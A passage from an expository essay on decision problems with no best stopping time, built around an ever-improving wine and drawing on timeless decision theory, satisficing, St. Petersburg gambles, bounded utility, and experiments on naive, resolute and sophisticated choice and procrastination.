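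The problem was still open around 2024, when commenters on the post returned to it. Demski suggested relying on human intuitions about what an AI should disregard. An AI might give up control to entities that people don't think exist if it disregards too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it disregards too little. Martín Soto agreed and argued that no general solution is possible. An agent can select too early, with too little information, or too late, with too much. To select at the right time, it would need to know beforehand which information it wants, and it usually couldn't find that out without taking the information in.

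These difficulties hardly arise in the wine case. In counterfactual mugging, starting beliefs matter because what the agent would do after heads affects what it gets after tails. But suppose the wine's owner doesn't know at first whether it improves quickly or slowly. Her choice about a slow wine has no effect on what she would have got from a quick one, so her policy can include a separate date for each. As with the urn, she loses nothing by revising her beliefs in the ordinary way.

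### Imagining a different answer

A timeless agent scores each possible output by imagining that its computation returned that output. But a computation returns only one output for a given input, so all but one of these imagined worlds are contradictory, like a world in which 123 times 456 is 50,000. Yudkowsky grants this, but replies that causal decision theorists imagine impossible worlds too, since in Newcomb's problem they picture themselves giving a different answer from an exact simulation of themselves. He says they could know that this is impossible, whereas his agent doesn't yet know which of its imagined worlds are impossible.

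He also grants that no experiment can show which theory describes such worlds correctly, because the theories can all predict the results of the act an agent performs and differ only about acts it doesn't perform. In favour of his own theory, he says that a timeless agent could try the other option once, out of curiosity, and get the result it had predicted.

Dai left the matter open, assuming that the agent has some "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities it needs. LessWrong's entry still describes the reasoning as not properly formalised.

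Demski gives an example in which an agent that selects policies seems to imagine the wrong result of an action. The agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing. However, it sometimes acts at random to learn, and if it crosses at one of those times, a troll blows up the bridge and it gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing would get it 0. It would then cross only at random, so crossing would indeed get it 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if the claim "crossing gets 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble with the button, it can then prove the claim itself. So it stays and gets 5, although it could have crossed safely and got 10. Demski says he hadn't checked this proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment.

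The owner of the wine can see what each policy would get her without imagining anything so obscure, provided she will carry out the one she selects. She will if she makes the same selection in the same way every year, and she can confirm this by calculation, without the kind of trust that kept anyone from pressing the button. But this leaves her later selves nothing to decide, which is what Demski and his co-authors disliked in 2025 about agents that choose a whole policy at once.

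### Success as the test of rationality

Yudkowsky's case for his theory rests largely on how well its followers do. Greene tries to turn this kind of argument into a method by comparing decision theories with medicines. If an experimenter varies only the player's act in Newcomb's problem and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always earns an extra $1,000. If she varies the decision theory that players use, starting before the prediction, players whose theory recommends taking one box mostly get $1 million. In Greene's view, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which experiment measures rationality.

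Greene favours varying the theory. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all keep people from their goals, and he finds it odd to think of rationality as another obstacle. But the test has to be fair. If a demon kills a theory's followers, that doesn't show that the theory fails, just as poisoning every patient who took a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. Greene also applies the idea to Satan's Apple. He thinks the case poses no puzzle for someone who cares only about the effects of single acts, and that such a person should just grant that Eve's choices lead her to disaster.

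The philosopher James Joyce defends causal decision theory against the charge that its followers end up poor. He imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and has $1 million. Rachel can wish she were more like Irene and still think she chose correctly, because the $1 million was never in her account. She envies the options Irene had rather than the choice Irene made. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel only needed to be someone who refuses the $1,000 to have had the same options.

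Whether or not Rachel's answer works, an owner who waits forever can't give it. A neighbour who drank an identical bottle in year 6 had the same options each year, and no predictor favoured either of them. The argument from success is therefore stronger against endless waiting than against taking both boxes.

The wine problem also shows that one of Yudkowsky's claims needs an exception for problems that have no last step. He holds that nothing can outperform a causal agent when outcomes depend only on what agents have actually done. The wine problem meets that condition, but a causal agent who always expects to drink the wine next year does worse than anyone who drinks it in year 1.

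But Greene's test can't single out a year either. On his account, an act is rational if a decision theory with optimal results recommends it. A theory that has the owner drink in year 6 has better results than one that has her wait forever, but worse results than one that has her drink in year 7. For any year, a later one is better, so no theory is optimal. Taken strictly, his account implies that nothing she could do is rational. Greene also allows theories to be better or worse guides depending on how they compare, which is enough to rule out waiting forever but not to settle when she should drink.

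## Choosing a stopping time when none is best

The owner of the wine can rule out never drinking it, because drinking it in any year would be better. But whichever year she picks, a later one would be better still. Since no year is best, rationality can't require her to choose the best one, and the question is what it can require instead.

Muñoz, in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, describes a dial with settings from 0 to 1. Leaving it at either end is disastrous, and between the ends, higher settings give better results. No setting is best, so the rule "choose the best setting" gives no guidance, not even against the two disastrous settings. Muñoz quotes Fehige's 1994 remark, "When the best options are lacking, then so are flawless accounts of the lack," and reports that the problem has led to a long debate with no clear winner.

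### Accepting what is good enough

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough, even if a better one is available. Peter Vallentyne writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Michael Slote's *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) defends the view that morality requires no more than satisficing. Vallentyne distinguishes this from a stricter demand to "almost maximize". A satisficer can use an absolute standard, such as "at least 100 units", while an almost-maximizer has to get close to the best available option.

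Suppose the wine gains one unit every year without limit. The owner can't come close to the best, because the wine will always be worth twice as much, or a million units more, in some later year. If she insists on at least 90 per cent of what she could have had, she rejects every year. If she sets an absolute standard of 100 units, she can drink the wine in year 100, because that standard doesn't depend on what later years offer.

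With the wine whose quality is 1 − (1/2)^t, either standard can work, because being within 0.01 of the supremum is the same as having a quality of at least 0.99, which the wine reaches in year 7. But an absolute standard can be too high. If a poorer wine never gets better than 0.5, an owner who insists on 0.99 waits forever, while one who wants to be within 0.01 of the supremum can drink it in year 6.

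Vallentyne saw a further problem with the absolute standard. If 100 units are good enough, then waiting in year 100 is good enough too, because the owner could get 101 units next year. She is therefore permitted to wait every year, and if she does, she ends up with nothing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the only solution is probably to judge whole strategies. Every strategy that yields at least 100 units is then permissible, but always waiting is not. The entry notes that this raises the question of why an act's permissibility should depend on a rule and not directly on the act's consequences.

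Judging strategies isn't enough to make her stop either, because she could keep replacing one permissible strategy with one that has her drink later. She has to stick to the strategy she adopts, as a resolute chooser would, or follow a stricter rule that requires her to drink as soon as the wine is good enough.

That stricter rule needs a defence, because satisficers usually have a reason to settle for less. Someone looking for a flat stops at a decent one because searching takes time. In another of Muñoz's cases, a person can take on up to a day of serious pain to spare a stranger twice as many hours of worse pain. A longer sacrifice would be better, but nobody has to make it, because it hurts. The owner of the wine has no such excuse, since she loses nothing by waiting another year. She can only say that if she treated every improvement that required no sacrifice as a reason to wait, she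 would never drink the wine.

### Ranking the choices

Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets someone choose any finite number of years to live. If each extra year adds to her utility but the total stays below some limit, they would advise her to pick a very large number, which gets her close to the limit. If every year adds the same amount, even this vague advice is useless, because a number is large only relative to an arbitrary threshold. They then rank the choices without saying which is rational. One year is better than none, two are better than one, and so on.

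A ranking puts never drinking the wine below drinking it in any given year, and it doesn't need an arbitrary threshold. But someone who asks God for one more minute has surely made a mistake that someone who asks for a trillion years has not, and the ranking seems to miss this. It puts the trillion years higher, but it puts infinitely many other choices above both.

If utility is bounded, we can measure how much each choice wastes. But if the wine gains a unit of utility every year forever, there is no limit to what the owner gives up, whichever year she picks.

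Rankings can also have gaps. The coin-toss bets that together guarantee a loss of $1 are an example. Someone who takes only the odd-numbered bets would have an expected gain of

$1.50 − $2.50 + $2.63 − $2.88 + $2.91 − …

The running total keeps moving between about $1.67 and −$1.33. Arntzenius and his co-authors say that such a collection generally has no place in the ranking, and they don't find this embarrassing, since it has no intuitive ranking either.

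### Whether every choice is wrong

Perhaps the owner acts irrationally whatever she does. In year 10 she knows that the wine would be better in year 11 and that she would lose nothing by waiting. The same is true every year, so if it is irrational to pass up such an improvement, it is irrational to drink in any year. Philosophers call this a rational dilemma. Greene's account of success, taken strictly, had the same consequence, because no theory of when to drink the wine is optimal.

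The difficulty with this view is that when we criticize a choice, we can usually name something the person should have done instead. A critic who tells the owner that she should have waited until year 11 would have made the same kind of complaint if she had waited. Someone who believes in rational dilemmas can accept this and say that she was unlucky to face such a choice. But they also need to say that some of her irrational choices are worse than others, or she would have no reason to prefer year 10 to never. They then give the same advice as Arntzenius and his co-authors, and disagree only about whether to call her irrational.

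Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, suggest a more forgiving standard. They object to choosing a strategy that is worse than some undominated alternative, but they don't think it especially blameworthy to choose a dominated strategy when every strategy is dominated. By that standard the owner may drink the wine in any year, because every better year is itself worse than another. But the standard doesn't condemn waiting forever either, because although every year is better than never, no year is undominated. It therefore has the same gap as "choose the best".

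A different principle would fill the gap by forbidding any option that is worse than all the others. It rules out never drinking the wine, but it allows the owner to drink it in year 1.

### Picking without a reason

Even if several years are acceptable, the owner has to settle on one. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and has no reason to choose one over the other. They say a real ass would go to one of the bales rather than starve. They offer this as an answer to the question of what could motivate a person to ask for one lifespan rather than another.

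The comparison with the ass doesn't justify the owner's choice, because her options are unequal. The ass can't be faulted for picking either bale, since the other is no better, but whichever year the owner picks, another would be better. Still, the story shows that an agent can act without a reason that singles out one option. The owner could drink the wine in the first year after 50 that comes to mind, and she would do far better than if she waited for a reason to prefer that year.

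Picking has to end, though. Muñoz mentions a case in which a man can save any number of people from starving by saying that number aloud. If he keeps adding digits to save more people, he never finishes saying the number and saves nobody. He then postpones forever within what was meant to be a single choice.

### Leaving it to a coin

The owner could let chance decide. Suppose again that the wine is worth t in year t. She waits until year 2 and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she drinks the wine. Otherwise, she waits until year 4, when the wine has doubled in value, and tosses again, then does the same in years 8, 16, 32 and so on.

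She will stop eventually with probability 1, because the chance of n tails in a row is (1/2)^n, which shrinks to zero. On average she tosses the coin only twice. But the expected value of her plan is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no finite total. These are the payoffs of a famous gamble, the St. Petersburg game. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that some people would say the sum approaches infinity, and not that it is infinite.) Measured by expected value, the plan is better than drinking in any fixed year.

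It looks less attractive given what she will probably get. She has a 1 in 2 chance of drinking the wine in year 2 and only a 1 in 512 chance of getting more than 1,000 units, while a plan to drink in year 1,000 gives her 1,000 for certain. The infinite expected value comes entirely from very large amounts with very small probabilities.

The plan isn't the best random plan, either. She could make her first toss in year 4 and leave everything else the same.

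| Toss on which heads first comes | Probability | Value if the first toss is in year 2 | Value if it is in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 32 |

Both plans have infinite expected value, so expected value doesn't rank one above the other. But the later plan is worth twice as much in every row, so it is better however the coin lands. She could improve it further by starting in year 8, or in year 1,024. Like the plans with a fixed chance of drinking at each step, this family has no best member.

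As with the earlier coin-toss plan, a sophisticated owner couldn't rely on herself to follow the coin, because whenever it landed heads, continuing would be worth more to her than drinking.

When the wine's quality after t years is 1 − (1/2)^t, any plan that picks the year at random has an expected quality below 1. Because the quality approaches 1 over time, some fixed year is better than that plan.

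### What a limit on utility would do

Since a plan with infinite expected value requires utilities without limit, perhaps rational people must have bounded utilities. If the owner's utility is 1 − (1/2)^t, she can get as close to 1 as she likes. Let ε be the shortfall she is willing to accept. She has to wait until

(1/2)^t ≤ ε

If she accepts a shortfall ε of one in a thousand, she waits until year 10. For one in a million she waits until year 20, and for one in a billion until year 30. But each further year halves the shortfall, so she can always get better wine by choosing a smaller ε. There is therefore no best ε, and choosing one is the same problem as choosing a year.

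To have a best year, she would need something besides a bound, such as a wine that reaches its highest quality, a yearly risk of breakage, or enough discounting.

Arntzenius and his co-authors doubt that a bound on utility would address the source of such puzzles in any case. They imagine an endless line of friends numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which each friend n gives $n to the one before. Everyone ends up $1 richer. Friend 5, for example, pays $5 and receives $6. The example requires an unlimited supply of something people want, but nobody in the line needs unbounded utility, only a preference for more money.

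### The case for a bound

Russell and Isaacs find most of the usual arguments for bounded utility weak. They say it is far from clear that people's values are in fact bounded, and that a theory of rationality should also cover possible people whose values differ from ours. They also distrust the intuition that it is foolish to give up a great deal for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because people judge large numbers badly. In a 1992 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, one group was willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group was to save 2,000.

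James Joyce argued more formally that unbounded utilities allow gambles with infinite utility, and that infinite utility conflicts with dominance. If a prize is worth ∞, then a 50% chance of the prize is also worth ∞, although having it for certain is plainly better. Russell and Isaacs reply that this only shows that a single symbol, ∞, is too crude to represent infinite values.

They think the serious trouble is that the St. Petersburg gamble is worth more than any amount it could pay. In their example, Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the gamble. Someone across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate gamble of the same kind and add $100. The trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own is still worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

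She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid, and she could have known this before she left. Staying at home therefore dominates her plan as carried out. Predicting her own choices protects her here, but not if the other person is coming to her and will first reveal what her own ticket paid. She knows she would then give up her ticket and $100 for the unknown one, so she pays $50 to prevent the meeting, although she could have held it and refused to trade. Lin could also settle on a strategy and stick to it, but Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to letting decision theory guide only one of her choices.

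Lin violates an extended version of a principle of standard decision theory. Under this principle, a person who would prefer X to Y whatever the answer to some question should also prefer X before she learns the answer. The standard version covers questions with finitely many possible answers. The extended version also covers questions with an infinite list of possible answers, such as how much a St. Petersburg ticket paid.

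Arntzenius and colleagues would reply that no single choice of Lin's was irrational and that she suffers only because she can't bind herself. Russell and Isaacs point out that this defence doesn't depend on infinity, so if it works, it also undermines the same kind of argument for the finite principle, which many decision theorists accept. This seems right, but it won't trouble someone like Hedden, who rejects all rules about how a person's choices at different times should fit together.

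### The case against a bound

The philosopher Vann McGee objected in 1999 that a bound would make people absurdly indifferent to the distant future. Suppose that every thousand years of happiness adds something to a person's utility, but the total can never pass some limit. The later additions must then shrink towards zero. So there is some future date such that she should give up a thousand years of utter happiness, beginning then, for a chocolate bar today. McGee found it hard to believe that reason could demand this. (As Russell and Isaacs note, he assumes that the chocolate bar adds the same amount of utility whatever her future is like.)

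Arntzenius and colleagues describe Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. Suppose the dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to him. If he prefers a one-in-a-million chance of some number of extra years, those years must be worth more than a million units. The same holds for every smaller chance, so his utilities have no upper bound. Yet his preferences seem coherent.

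Russell and Isaacs agree that Methuselah's preferences seem fine, and find such cases even more compelling when they involve saving large numbers of other people from harm. But if Methuselah were offered the right gamble, he would stake any finite lifespan on it and could get into the same trouble as Lin. Russell and Isaacs say they aren't sure what to think.

They do prove that the extended principle requires something slightly weaker than a bound. One thing counts as at least twice as good as another if an even chance of the first, with some fixed baseline otherwise, is at least as good as getting the second for certain. The principle forbids an endless series of options in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. It therefore rules out an owner whose wine is worth 1 in year 1, 2 in year 2, 4 in year 4, 8 in year 8 and so on, if she ranks gambles by expected value. But it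 allows one thing to be infinitely better than another. For example, someone may value a trip to the aquarium so highly that any chance of it, however small, outweighs a guaranteed trip to the park.

Even satisfying this principle doesn't guarantee a best time to stop. The owner whose utility is 1 − (1/2)^t satisfies it and still has no best year. Gracely's Ms C, who values heaven infinitely more than avoiding another day of torment, could also satisfy it if there were a limit to how bad she thought a longer stay in hell could be. Each day would still offer her a better chance of heaven than the day before, so no day would be the best one to play.

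## What people do in sequential choice experiments

Defenders of sophisticated choice doubt that people can carry out a plan once they would rather drop it. Since the 1990s economists have tested this, mostly by having students play small gambles in stages. The main difficulty is that plans can't be observed. As Hey and Lotito point out, people who are asked what they intend to do have no incentive to answer honestly, and the question may give them the idea of planning. If the experimenter holds them to their answer, the experimenter can't learn whether they would have kept to the plan voluntarily.

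### Telling the three types apart

At the start, Hey and Lotito's agent wants to gamble on £50, but she prefers the certain £30 if she reaches the choice. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and experimenters can use it to separate the types. In one tree in the experiment, a subject can take a lottery that pays £31 with a probability of 25 per cent and £1 otherwise. If she passes it up, she has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between a certain £30 and an 80 per cent chance of £50, and otherwise gets nothing. Suppose she prefers a 20 per cent chance of £50 to the £31 lottery.

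| Type | First choice | If she reaches the second choice | Most she would pay to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | passes up the lottery | takes the £30 | what a 20% chance of £50 is worth to her |
| Resolute | passes up the lottery | gambles | what a 20% chance of £50 is worth to her |
| Sophisticated | takes the lottery | does not get there | what the lottery is worth to her |

The experimenters can therefore infer what a subject expects to do from the price she offers, without asking her. Fifty students at the University of York played twelve trees and bid for each one in an auction. For every four trees, they had fifteen minutes to practise and choose their bids. The experimenters secretly fixed the chance moves in the real rounds to observe choices late in the tree, a deception they admit in a footnote.

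People also give different answers about 25 to 35 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice. Hey and Lotito therefore didn't rely on any single choice, but assigned each subject to the type whose predicted behaviour best fitted her twelve bids and twelve sets of decisions. Some of these labels are only best guesses. For one subject, one version of their model gave a probability of 63 per cent to naive choice, 31 per cent to sophisticated choice and 6 per cent to resolute choice.

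Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 71 subjects in Rome a simpler task. Each subject divided €40 between Left and Right. The computer picked a side with known probabilities, and the subject lost whatever she had put on the other. She then divided what remained between Left and Right again, and a second draw decided which part she won. Each subject did this 27 times with different probabilities, and the experimenters paid her for one of the rounds.

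The next table gives their predictions for a moderately risk-averse person who overweights small probabilities. Left has a 60 per cent chance of coming up in the first draw and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance in the second.

| Type | Euros on Left at first | Of those, euros on Left again |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 28.88 | 23.32 |
| Naive | 28.88 | 19.93 |
| Sophisticated | 24.69 | 17.04 |
| Myopic | 20.00 | 13.80 |

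The naive and resolute subjects start the same way, but the naive subjects reconsider after the first draw and spread their money more evenly. "Myopic" here means treating the first draw as the last, which is different from being naive.

### How many people each study counted as resolute

Expected utility maximisers behave the same way whichever type they are, so the labels are most meaningful for people whose preferences clearly depart from expected utility. The table gives the numbers for everyone and for that smaller group.

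| Study and group | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, all 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 | not tested |
| Hey and Lotito, 28 clear departures | 15 | 12 | 1 | not tested |
| Hey and Panaccione, all 71 | 9 | 39 | 16 | 7 |
| Hey and Panaccione, 35 clear departures | 2 | 24 | 7 | 2 |

Resolute choosers make up 40 per cent of the York sample and 55 per cent of the Rome sample. Sophisticated choosers are a minority in both, although economists usually model people with inconsistent preferences as sophisticated. The samples differ most in naive choice, which fits half of the York students but only 13 per cent of the subjects in Rome.

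The share of subjects who were resolute surprised both teams. Hey and Lotito had expected resoluteness to be difficult. They suggest that their subjects used the fifteen minutes to work out a strategy and saw that it was better to stick to it. Hey and Panaccione thought their software, if anything, discouraged resolute play, because it presented the problem one stage at a time.

Their figures are uncertain because, for 35 of the 71 subjects, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5 per cent level. Among the 24 who had a clear best-fitting type and whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility, 18 were resolute, 4 sophisticated, 2 myopic and none naive. The resolute share is higher in this group than in the full sample, but the group is only a third of the subjects. The published version, Hey and Panaccione (2011), in *Dynamic decision making*, also reports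 a resolute majority.

The method also assumes that a resolute subject treats a 25 per cent chance of an 80 per cent chance as a 20 per cent chance. *When Allais meets Ulysses* found violations of this rule that depended on how large the probabilities were, and a subject who violates it could be misclassified. When the odds are unknown, people may also change their minds because of how they revise their beliefs. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* sorts people into the same three types, and its data reject the standard rule for revising beliefs for more than half of its subjects.

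### Comparing groups instead of individuals

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) gave different groups different decision trees, for real money, and compared the groups' choices without trying to classify individuals. The choices violated "timing independence", the principle that people choose the same way whether they decide before a preliminary chance event or after it. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* reports another experiment in which the principle failed. If everyone were resolute, the principle would have held, so at least some of the subjects weren't resolute. But comparing groups can't show what share of people belong to each type.

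Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) tested separability directly in *Are bygones bygones?* Of their 377 subjects at Nottingham, 48 chose between £8 and an 80 per cent chance of £14. The others first had to get through a risk that gave each of them a one in four chance of staying in the game. Some picked one of eight squares, knowing that six were losers, and others picked six of the eight, one after another, knowing that one was a loser. The 96 who survived then faced the same choice as the first 48.

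Resolute people with common ratio preferences should gamble more often after surviving an earlier risk than people who faced none, because at the start of the tree they would have planned to gamble. The survivors gambled slightly less often, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the result does not support resolute choice.

It doesn't refute Hey and Panaccione's figures either, because the expected effect is small. If 30 per cent of people have common ratio preferences and half of those are resolute, the share who gamble would be only 15 percentage points higher among the survivors. A comparison of 96 people with 48 would miss a difference that small more often than not. Each subject also made only one real choice, whereas the York students had practised and had plenty of time to plan.

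### Plans that people state and then abandon

Another approach is to ask people for their plans and then observe what they do. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2023, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025), Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues did this with about 190,000 customers of an online broker and 2,621 participants in experiments.

The broker made every trader who opened a position set a loss limit and a gain limit at which to sell. On average, traders set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, risking, say, a 10 per cent loss for the chance of a 20 per cent gain. They planned to sell early if they were losing and hold on if they were gaining. But after losses they moved the loss limit further away, and after gains they sold before reaching the gain limit.

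On its own, this doesn't show dynamic inconsistency. Traders can learn about a company from changes in its share price, which gives them a reason to change their plans. Some may also have set a distant gain limit only because the broker required one.

The experiments avoid both problems. Participants could repeatedly accept a fair gamble with fixed odds and stop whenever they liked. Some first had to set binding limits, which gave them a reason to state the plan they wanted. More than 80 per cent of these plans were to stop early after losses, and only 7 per cent were to stop early after gains. The average gain limit was more than three times the loss limit. But participants who chose as they went along were significantly more likely to stop after winning than after losing. This is roughly what the theory of naive gambling predicts.

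Some people seem to have anticipated this, since more participants were willing to start gambling if they could bind themselves to a plan. In another version, participants set limits but could ignore them. They were as willing to start as those with binding limits, but most then departed from their plans.

This version comes closest to testing resolute choice directly, because people made a plan, knew they could drop it, and had learned nothing that gave them a reason to. Most dropped the plan anyway. They behaved as if stating a plan would help them, so they weren't simply naive, but they overestimated how much it would help.

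Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast with Hey and Panaccione's resolute majority. Their subjects saw one chance event and then made one more decision. Heimer's participants could face a long run of gambles and learned after each one whether they had won or lost. People probably find it easier to keep to a plan when they have only one occasion to break it, and when they aren't trying to win back a loss.

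People also revise plans about work. In an experiment that Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger published in 2015, people divided tedious tasks between two dates, once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. The second time, they tended to leave more of the work for later. This design is well suited to detecting a present bias because people make the same comparison at two different times. Some might be more tired on the day than they expected, but others would have more energy, so such surprises alone shouldn't push the whole group towards delay.

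### Why a rush at the deadline proves little

Many people pay parking fines, file taxes and choose health plans at the last minute. Someone with consistent preferences who hardly discounts the future may still put off a task until an easier day, so delay alone does not prove that preferences are inconsistent.

In the earlier example, sending the parcel takes an effort of 2 on a quiet day and 18 on a busy one. Suppose that each day has a one in ten chance of being quiet, that there is no penalty for delay, and that the sender has ten days. Someone with no bias towards the present sends the parcel on the first quiet day, or on day 10 if none comes. The chance that the first nine days are all busy is 0.9^9, so she has about a 39 per cent chance of sending it on the last day and at most a 10 per cent chance on any earlier day. A researcher who saw only the dates on which many such senders acted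 would find a large rush at the deadline.

If the sender has Akerlof's bias, with b = 1.5, sending the parcel on a quiet day feels like 3, compared with an average of at least 8.2 if he waits, so he sends it. On a busy day before the deadline, sending it feels like 27, compared with at most 16.4 if he waits, so he waits. He sends the parcel on the same days as the unbiased person, whether or not he foresees his bias.

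Heidhues and Strack prove a general version of this in *Identifying Procrastination from the Timing of Choices*. In their model, the net benefit of doing the task varies randomly from day to day, and the researcher can't observe it. The researcher then can't infer how biased people are towards the present from when they finish, even if their long-run discount factor is known. Nor can the researcher use finishing times to tell naive people from sophisticated ones. Assuming a particular pattern of net benefits makes an estimate possible, but the estimate depends on that assumption.

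Knowing what people expected helps to identify procrastination. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, say that someone procrastinates only if she does a task with a lower probability than she planned. On day 1, the unbiased sender could predict a 39 per cent chance that she would still have the parcel on day 10. If 60 per cent of people who made this prediction still had the parcel on day 10, they would have procrastinated in this sense.

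Even that wouldn't prove that their preferences had changed. Kosowsky (2024), in *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination*, describes someone who is waiting for the right moment and overestimates how eager she is to do the task. Each moment seems like a bad one, but she blames bad luck and expects better ones later. Her preferences are consistent, but she is wrong about what they are. Kosowsky cites experiments from 2020 and 2024 from which researchers concluded that optimistic people put tasks off.

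### Paying for deadlines and gyms

Kosowsky's procrastinator has no interest in binding herself, so a demand for commitment might seem better evidence of a conflict between present and later preferences. In a 2002 study, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let students set their own deadlines for course papers, with penalties for lateness. Many chose dates before the end of the course, although the latest possible dates would have left them more freedom.

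Expecting to procrastinate does not fully explain why people choose early deadlines. Heidhues and Strack show that if the benefits and costs of a task follow the same random pattern every day, even a person with a present bias never chooses an earlier deadline, because it gives her fewer chances of an easy day. With the parcel, moving the deadline from day 10 to day 5 would raise the expected effort from about 7.6 to 11.4. Students with several papers to write may also fear that the work will pile up, so that waiting makes the task harder.

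Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's 2006 study of gym contracts has a similar difficulty. Many members who paid a flat monthly fee went so rarely that paying for each visit would have been cheaper. Christensen and Murooka cite this study and the one on deadlines as evidence of procrastination. The most obvious explanation is that members expected to go more often than they did, which would make them at least partly naive. A sophisticated person might also choose a flat fee, because it makes each visit free and so gives her one less excuse to stay at home. To tell these explanations apart, one also needs to know how often the members expected to go.

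### What follows for resolute choice

The experiments count against the claim that nobody can be resolute. In Hey and Panaccione's task, resolute choice best describes most subjects, including most of those who clearly fit one type. But these subjects may not have had to resist any temptation to change their plans. A subject who worked out at the start how much she wanted on each final outcome could enter those amounts without noticing that she would now prefer a different division. Hammond's addict would find it much harder to stick to a plan, as Heimer's participants did after a few losses.

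These findings don't settle whether resolute choice is rational. Even if 55 per cent of people keep to their plans, the other 45 per cent may be right not to. Nor does the failure of Heimer's participants to follow their plans show that the plans had no authority. McClennen could call these participants imperfectly rational, and Hedden could deny that they had any reason to do what they had earlier planned.

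Heimer and colleagues tried to determine whether people's original plans or their later departures from them better reflect what they want. In a separate study, they changed how the choices were presented but not the stakes, and they took the results to favour the original plans. By that standard, people lose a good deal by departing from their plans. Hey and Panaccione suggest that governments may have less need to intervene if most people are resolute, but only if people's initial preferences are their true ones, and they say nobody knows whether they are.

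We also can't learn much from this evidence about the owner of the EverBetter wine. The subjects who kept to a plan kept to the one that had looked best to them at the start. No plan looks best to her, and these experiments don't test whether a person would keep to a date she knew from the start was worse than the next.
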